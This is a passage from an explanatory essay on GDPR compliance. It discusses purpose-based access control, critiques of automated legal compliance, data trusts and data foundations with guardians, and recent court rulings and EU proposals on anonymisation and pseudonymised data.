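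Van Binsbergen and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a user's purposes directly, and that people may have reasons to misstate them. Some researchers have tried to infer the purpose from the workflow in which a request occurs, instead of asking the user. This would help if the fraud workflow gave access only to the accounts under investigation, although the lawyer could still misuse those.

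Access control also checks conditions only at the moment of access. If the lawyer copies card numbers into a spreadsheet, closing the project hides the original table but not the copy. Computer scientists developed usage control for this kind of problem. It keeps checking the conditions while someone is using the data, and can withdraw permission or stop the processing. But van Binsbergen and colleagues found that usage control systems did not deal with purpose.

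A purpose label also does not help much in deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. Suppose the bank later wants to use its fraud records to set credit limits. Article 6(4) requires it to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the type of data, the possible consequences for customers and any safeguards, such as pseudonymisation. Customers probably expect their bank to look for fraud, but they may not expect it to lower their credit limit because someone once stole their card. Someone has to weigh these factors for the particular case.

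Stalla-Bourdillon told Gannon that Immuta helps put purpose limitation and data minimisation into practice, but that it is "only a piece of software". It cannot determine whether a purpose is legitimate or whether to accept the remaining risk.

### The rule-of-law objection

Some legal scholars would worry about automated compliance even if the software had none of these gaps. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) argues that replacing lawyers with code merely moves responsibility to the people who write it. He wants particular people to be responsible for legal judgements and to explain them in ordinary language.

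One of Pasquale's examples is about privacy compliance. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University broke US health privacy rules down into subjects, actions and objects that a computer could process. One rule requires a healthcare provider to post a notice for patients to read. The researchers could represent the provider, the posting and the notice, but Pasquale asks whether the provider must make sure anyone reads it, and what should happen if a patient refuses to sign. Duties can also conflict, as when a company has to preserve data as evidence but delete the same data to comply with minimisation. He thinks a lawyer has to weigh the risks.

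In *Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past*, Hildebrandt worries that code fixes an interpretation before anyone knows which cases will arise. Roger Brownsword raised a different objection in a paper for a 2023 seminar organised by COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law. He distinguishes compliance, where people could break a rule but choose to follow it, from mere conformity, which is all that software secures when it makes a breach impossible. Such software leaves people less room to act as responsible agents. He accepts that law cannot guarantee obedience and thinks that both law and software carry risks as forms of governance.

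Immuta agrees with much of this criticism. It calls automation that replaces legal judgement "substitutive", and cites copyright filters that block lawful uploads as one example. It also notes that legal concepts are often open lists. The GDPR's article on security mentions encryption and pseudonymisation only as examples, so a programmer cannot turn it into a complete checklist.

The alternative is supportive automation, where software reduces human intervention but an informed person with legal expertise remains in charge and accountable. Pasquale draws much the same distinction and calls this kind "complementary". Immuta uses the term "compliance automation" for supportive automation inside organisations. The software must be able to execute the lawyer's decisions, and other people must be able to trace and contest them.

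Immuta adds that compliance differs from the work of courts and legislatures. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because Pasquale explicitly applies his argument to corporate compliance.

An automated policy is supportive while lawyers are writing it, but looks more substitutive when the software later applies it to a request with no lawyer present. The lawyers have made their judgement before knowing the facts of the request, which is close to Hildebrandt's concern. Immuta even presents removing "day-to-day human involvement in policy decision making" as a goal in its product documentation.

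The problem is less serious because every automated policy should have an owner who can be asked for reasons, and the organisation can add exceptions. The stakes are also lower than in criminal law, since a wrong refusal usually just delays an analyst's work.

A wrong approval is more serious because the bank's customers bear the harm. Immuta explains contestability mainly as a way for an organisation to adapt its rules when circumstances change. Customers can still exercise their GDPR rights, but the white paper gives them no procedure for challenging a policy.

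At the same seminar, Orla Lynskey proposed to examine whether such software would help or hinder regulators. Clear audit trails could make enforcement easier, but controllers that translate principles into instructions gain some power to make the rules, and a "veneer of compliance" could hide bad practice. In the bank's log, for example, the lawyer's search for her ex-husband would appear under "fraud detection" like everyone else's searches.

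### Making purpose more than a label

In *Towards a Purpose-Based Access Control Model Derived from the Purpose Limitation Principle* (2023), Amsterdam researchers Kebede, van Binsbergen and colleagues model a purpose as an action or a sequence of actions. They derive permissions from the relationships between actions and illustrate their matching algorithm with healthcare research. In the bank, "fraud detection" might become a sequence such as opening a disputed payment, comparing it with the customer's earlier payments and writing a report. Software could then compare a request with the sequence, which it cannot do with the label alone.

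An Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Normative control for data access in healthcare research* (2026), describes a model in which specific purposes inherit permissions from general ones. It also includes a system for tracking duties that come with access, such as those with deadlines. The evaluation used research workflows from a registry for childhood brain tumours.

The 2025 system by van Binsbergen and colleagues separates actions from purposes. A purpose is a goal, and an action is a "prerequisite" of that goal if it is necessary to achieve it. The researchers wrote general GDPR rules in eFLINT, a programming language for legal norms. Privacy experts then supply the judgements about each case, known as qualifications. One rule, slightly simplified and with plainer labels, is:

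Allowed(U, A, P, D) if Necessary(A, P) and SameOrNarrower(P, P′) and HasBasis(C, P′, D) and ActsFor(U, C, P′)

In words, user U may perform action A on dataset D for purpose P if four conditions hold. The action must be necessary for P. P must be the same as, or a narrower version of, a purpose P′. The controller C must have a legal basis for using D for P′, which also requires P′ to be specific enough and known to the people in the dataset. U must be the controller or have an agreement to process data on C's behalf for P′. Another rule covers a new purpose that is compatible with P′ but not a narrower version of it.

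The researchers' example is a company that has a contract to deliver goods to Bob. The company may print his invoice, because this is necessary for the delivery. The system blocks it from printing a personalised offer, which is a form of marketing, unless an expert has declared that purpose compatible with delivery. The company could instead ask for Bob's consent, but the request would have to specify personalised offers, because "marketing" is too vague.

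The system refuses processing by default, and it cannot authorise processing on the ground that two purposes are compatible unless someone has assessed their compatibility. Each pair of purposes needs its own assessment. An expert who finds advertising compatible with customer service, and customer service compatible with delivery, must still decide whether advertising is compatible with delivery. Otherwise a company could, in a series of small steps, end up using a delivery address to build an advertising profile.

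This answers Pasquale better than a project label does, because an auditor can find the judgement behind a permission and dispute it. But a wrong qualification still produces a wrong permission, and the user still states her own purpose. The rules do not yet cover the GDPR's special conditions for sensitive data, such as health records. Van Binsbergen and colleagues had not evaluated the system in real use, and they left open whether it is realistic to ask lawyers and privacy experts to maintain its policies.

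## How would she make data sharing between organisations trustworthy?

A bank can impose one set of rules on all its analysts, but when several organisations share data, none of them can give the others orders. Each also has reasons to hold back, because sharing might help a competitor, reveal that its own records are poor, or damage its reputation if someone else leaks them. In the late 2010s, people proposed the data trust as one solution.

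There was no agreement on what a data trust was, or on whether it should be a trust in the legal sense. Stalla-Bourdillon, Thuermer and colleagues, in *Data protection by design* (2020), define it broadly as a legal, technical and organisational structure for sharing data. In their view, its trustworthiness depends more on the process it follows than on its legal form. They also argue that organisational measures have to come before technical ones. Nobody can choose a suitable way to mask records until someone has decided who will use them and why.

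### Eight steps for a data pool

In their scenario, a few organisations want to pool data, much of it personal or anonymised, and share it with one another and perhaps with outsiders. Suppose that three bus companies pool their ticket records to find out where passengers miss connections. The authors divide the work into a data layer (preparing the data), an access layer (letting people find them) and a process layer (approving each use). They spread eight steps across these layers, which put the earlier compliance workflow into practice for a group:

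| Layer | Step | In the bus companies' pool |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1. Make sure every member knows the legal requirements | The smallest company's staff get extra training |
| Data | 2. Identify people with the authority and expertise to decide | Each company names a manager and a privacy officer |
| Data | 3. Issue guidelines for recognising personal data and high-risk processing | Staff learn that a travel card number can point to a person |
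| Data | 4. Remove unnecessary personal data by a standard procedure | Each company deletes names and replaces card numbers with codes |
| Access | 5. Define who may have access and why, treating raw data and descriptions of the data separately | University researchers may browse a list of the tables but not the journeys |
| Access | 6. Provide a standard, monitored route to the data, or rules for direct exchange that allow audits | Analysts use a shared system that logs their queries |
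| Process | 7. Assess the risks of each use, and again for every new purpose | A plan to target advertising at passengers needs its own assessment |
| Process | 8. Tailor the data to the query | A question about average delays gets an average, without individual journeys |

Most of these steps are about people and decisions. The authors leave differential privacy and similar techniques until step 8, when the members know what the analyst wants to find out. This order makes sense, but if the members discover at step 8 that no available technique would let the analyst answer the question without exposing passengers, they should go back and reconsider the purpose. The authors partly allow for this, because they want the risk assessment to start during pooling and the members to review it before anyone reuses the data.

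### What happened in Data Pitch

The authors drew on their experience in Data Pitch, an EU-funded programme that ran from January 2017 to December 2019. It matched companies and public bodies that held data with start-ups and other small firms that wanted to build something with that data.

Every participating organisation signed a contract. Data holders and small firms also filled in questionnaires about the data they planned to share or reuse, and the programme's staff suggested ways to reduce the risks. For instance, if a data holder offered pseudonymised records, the staff could recommend further safeguards. The small firms had to sign an ethics statement, and some had to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they started. The programme also gave the small firms a legal toolkit, workshops and interactive decision trees.

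Applicants could search descriptions of datasets on a platform without seeing the data, much as in step 5. The authors concluded that responsible sharing needs people from across a business, including security experts, data scientists and strategists, with support from senior managers when a decision is unclear. They also concluded that participants need an agreed process for making those decisions.

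This account comes from people who worked on the programme. They did not compare the participants with similar firms that shared data without such help, and they report no figures on how many risks the questionnaires revealed or how many plans changed as a result. Data Pitch shows that large organisations and small firms can follow a process like this one, but it is unknown whether the process prevented any harm.

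The programme also departed in an important way from the authors' own advice, at step 8, to avoid methods that move data unnecessarily. In most Data Pitch projects, the data holder sent the data to the small firm's own systems or to a cloud account that the firm paid for. In a minority, the data stayed on the holder's systems or in a cloud account under the holder's name.

Direct exchange is compatible with step 6 if someone can audit it, and a start-up may need its own copy of the data to build a product. Once the start-up has that copy, though, the data holder depends mainly on the contract and the start-up's honesty.

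### A foundation with a guardian

At step 7, the data trust is meant to decide whether to permit a use. If the trust is only a contract between three bus companies, those companies have to refuse their own requests. Process alone does not solve this. Stalla-Bourdillon had proposed a legal form for data sharing in a 2019 white paper, before the article on data trusts appeared.

Stalla-Bourdillon, Carmichael and Wintour develop this proposal, which they call a data foundation, in *Fostering trustworthy data sharing* (2021). It builds on the foundations laws that Jersey passed in 2009 and Guernsey in 2012. A foundation under these laws is a legal entity that pursues stated purposes. Its charter and regulations would serve as the rulebook for sharing, and its council would make the decisions. A guardian, who must be independent of the council, supervises it.

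The guardian is the feature of a Jersey foundation that most attracts Stalla-Bourdillon and her co-authors. Every Jersey foundation must have a guardian, who needs no connection with the island. Unless the charter and regulations forbid it, the guardian can veto the council's decisions, and can also authorise actions the rules did not foresee. If the bus companies' representatives voted to sell journey records to an advertiser, the guardian could stop them. She and her co-authors expect the job to require expertise in law, risk and information technology, so the guardian may itself be an organisation.

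They compare this with other legal forms. A trust under English law is not a legal entity, so it cannot take on some of the liability of the organisations that supply and use the data. It may have a "protector" or "enforcer", but with less power than a guardian. A contract can name an outside reviewer, but it does not create a separate body that can be held responsible for the data. Their starting point is an earlier report for the Open Data Institute, which also considered companies, public bodies and community interest companies.

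Outside the Channel Islands, the authors favour a company limited by guarantee, which has members but needs no initial capital. It can reproduce most of the structure, with articles of association as the rulebook and a board in place of the council. But English law has no equivalent of the guardian, so the founders would have to create one in the articles. The authors leave open whether this would be enough. It might not be, because members can normally amend a company's articles by a large majority, and they might weaken a guardian who refused them too often unless the founders had protected the role.

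Passengers have no part in the eight steps of 2020. The 2021 article offers four ways to include them:

- a citizens' representative with a compulsory seat on the decision-making body
- an advisory group that reports to that body
- citizen panels that influence important decisions, such as how to evaluate the reuse of data
- a guardian with defined duties to represent citizens

These options give people very different amounts of power. A representative on the board has a vote but may always be outvoted, and the board can ignore an advisory group. A guardian with a veto and a duty to citizens could block a decision. The paper leaves the choice open and lists citizen representation among the matters for further work.

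They also leave open who appoints the guardian, who pays the guardian and who can dismiss the guardian. If the bus companies do all three, the guardian is formally independent of the council but has a good reason to keep the council's members happy. The authors hope that certification will give well-run foundations a competitive advantage. They had an interest in the idea's success, because they were developing a code of conduct and wanted to create a certification scheme themselves.

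Money may be an even bigger problem. The EU already regulates neutral services that help others share data. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, reports that an evaluation found the rules too strict for these services to find a sustainable financial model. The draft would make the regime voluntary and let the services sell other products without setting up a separate company. This would make it easier for them to make money, but it would also relax the separation that was supposed to keep them neutral.

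If the foundation governs data that it does not hold, the proposal is consistent with Stalla-Bourdillon's view in 2019 that a trusted architecture is often better than a trusted third party because it moves the data less. The 2020 article allows a data trust to leave each dataset with its owner, and a foundation could do the same. Its council would approve uses, its guardian would supervise, and analysts would query the data where they are. The authors had not yet built a prototype when they published the 2021 article.

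### Why anonymity matters so much

A data foundation's rules would cover all its data, personal or not. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues made the rules this broad because data can become personal when someone links them to other data or uses them in a new way. The GDPR applies only to personal data, so if the coded bus journeys are anonymous, a recipient needs no legal basis to use them, may keep them for as long as it likes and can ignore the original purpose. Organisations that share data therefore have a strong incentive to call them anonymous.

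The 2020 article recommends that organisations anonymise data whenever they can, but notes that this may remove detail researchers need, as in some studies of patients. In the same year, Stalla-Bourdillon and Alfred Rossi called for judging anonymisation by risk. The legal dispute since then has been about whose ability to identify people counts. For example, the bus company can look up which passenger has which code, but a university that receives only the codes cannot.

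The EU Court of Justice addressed this on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. *Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) sets out the facts. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. It invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. Each person first proved their identity, and the agency then gave each comment a random 33-character code. It filtered and grouped the comments and sent some to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the identity records.

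People complained that the agency's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed and held that Deloitte had received personal data. A lower EU court partly annulled this decision, and the EDPS appealed.

The Court of Justice found that the lower court had made legal errors, but it did not fully accept the supervisor's argument either. It held that pseudonymised data may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot undo the protective measures, provided those measures also actually prevent the recipient from identifying people by other means, such as comparing the data with other sources. The remaining risk of identification must be insignificant.

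When the agency collected the comments, it could identify who had written them, so it had to tell those people who would receive the data, even if the comments were anonymous for Deloitte. The Court sent the case back to the lower court, but the parties then withdrew it, according to the Internet Policy Review's *A landmark ruling without a sequel*. So no court applied the new test to Deloitte's copy.

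### Her reading of the ruling

Stalla-Bourdillon accepts that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, but she objects to the conclusion that replacing names with codes is enough. As she reads the ruling, whoever claims that data are anonymous has to show that identification is unlikely. In the bus companies' pool, a neighbour could easily recognise a passenger who boards alone at a village stop at 5:12 every weekday, even if a code replaces the passenger's name.

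She also thinks the Court paid too little attention to outsiders. It considered what the expected recipient could do, but a hacker or a dishonest employee may have more information or more motivation. She prefers the "motivated intruder" test used by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which is whether someone determined to identify a person would probably succeed. She would judge the risk by whether the data distinguish one person from another and whether an attacker could get the extra information needed to name that person.

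When people could suffer serious harm, she would consider only the first factor. An advertiser that profiles passenger 4471 and decides what to show her can affect her without learning her name.

Under her approach, a recipient may have to limit access, restrict purposes and sign a contract for its data to count as anonymous. Oddly, these are much the same measures that the GDPR would require if the data were personal. If the data are anonymous, though, the recipient does not have to give people access to their data or find a legal basis. It also has to keep its controls working, since the risk may change as soon as someone copies the data elsewhere.

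Two judgments from February 2026 support her caution. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) discusses a French case about GERS, a company that ran something very like a data pool. GERS held about 78 million customer codes from 8,500 pharmacies in one database and 4 million patient codes from doctors in another. The records had no names, but they included age, sex, illnesses, medicines and dates, sometimes with the exact time of a visit. The French regulator found that someone with an ordinary spreadsheet program could reconstruct individual patients' treatment. The country's highest administrative court agreed that the data were personal, and considered it irrelevant that nobody had identified a patient.

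The UK case began with a cyberattack on the retailer DSG, which affected more than 5.6 million payment cards. For most of them, the attackers got only the card number and expiry date. DSG argued that these were not personal data in the attackers' hands, so its legal duty to keep personal data secure did not cover the theft. One tribunal accepted this, but the Court of Appeal held that because DSG could identify its customers, it had to protect their data against everyone, including thieves who could not identify them.

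This case means that a bus company could not excuse weak security by arguing that a hacker would find only codes. But it was about security under an older law, so it does not settle when a recipient's data are anonymous.

In 2025 the EDPB and the European Commission drafted joint guidelines for very large search engines that must share anonymised search data with rivals. As Stalla-Bourdillon reports, the regulators consider it indispensable to alter the data, and use contracts, access limits and monitoring to reduce the remaining risk. Their position is consistent with her view that organisational decisions come first, because she is talking about the order in which people choose measures. But it rules out a data pool that relies on promises alone. She doubts that removing names and generalising a few details would be enough for search queries, which increasingly resemble conversations with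 a chatbot.

The EDPB accepts in its July draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that the answer may vary from one organisation to another. The guidelines are meant to replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation closed on 30 October.

### The attempt to rewrite the definition

Eleven weeks after the ruling, the Commission proposed adding its own version to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Under its definition, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

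Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Déjà vu in data protection law*, argues that this keeps the most convenient part of the ruling and omits the qualifications. A company might claim that only its own skills matter, so it can ignore hackers, later recipients and modern methods of measuring the risk. It might also claim that the law doesn't cover profiling people by code. In an earlier case about online advertising, the Court held that a string of characters recording a user's consent choices was personal data when someone could link it to an identifier such as an IP address.

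She considers the proposal weaker than several foreign laws. California requires companies that hold de-identified data to commit publicly not to re-identify anyone and to bind recipients by contract. US health privacy law allows organisations to de-identify data either by removing 18 types of identifier or by having an expert document that the risk of re-identification is "very small". The contrast with the expert option is less clear, since she acknowledges that it, like the proposal, focuses on the expected recipient, but it does require a qualified person to carry out and document the assessment.

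Her worst cases are arguments that companies could try but courts might well reject. The proposal's preamble repeats the Court's requirement that the risk be insignificant. Even so, an organisation sharing data would have had to wait for a court to decide how much of the ruling still applied.

The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal, after giving the EDPB eight weeks to comment. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on a law and economics blog, supported both changes and warned against letting the body that enforces the law also define its scope. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor worried instead that the Commission could use technical rules to change the scope of a fundamental right. Both concerns are reasonable, and the courts can correct either body only after someone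 brings a case.

The Council, which represents the member states, deleted both provisions. Its June 2026 draft would instead have the EDPB write an opinion on techniques and criteria after a public consultation. Controllers would remain responsible for showing that nobody else could identify people from their pseudonymised data. If an organisation passed data to someone who could identify the people in it, the data could become personal for both. A university that gave coded bus journeys to an advertiser with a large customer database might then have GDPR duties that it could have tried to avoid under the Commission's text.

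On 21 October 2026, the Council agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). Negotiations on the final law can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position.
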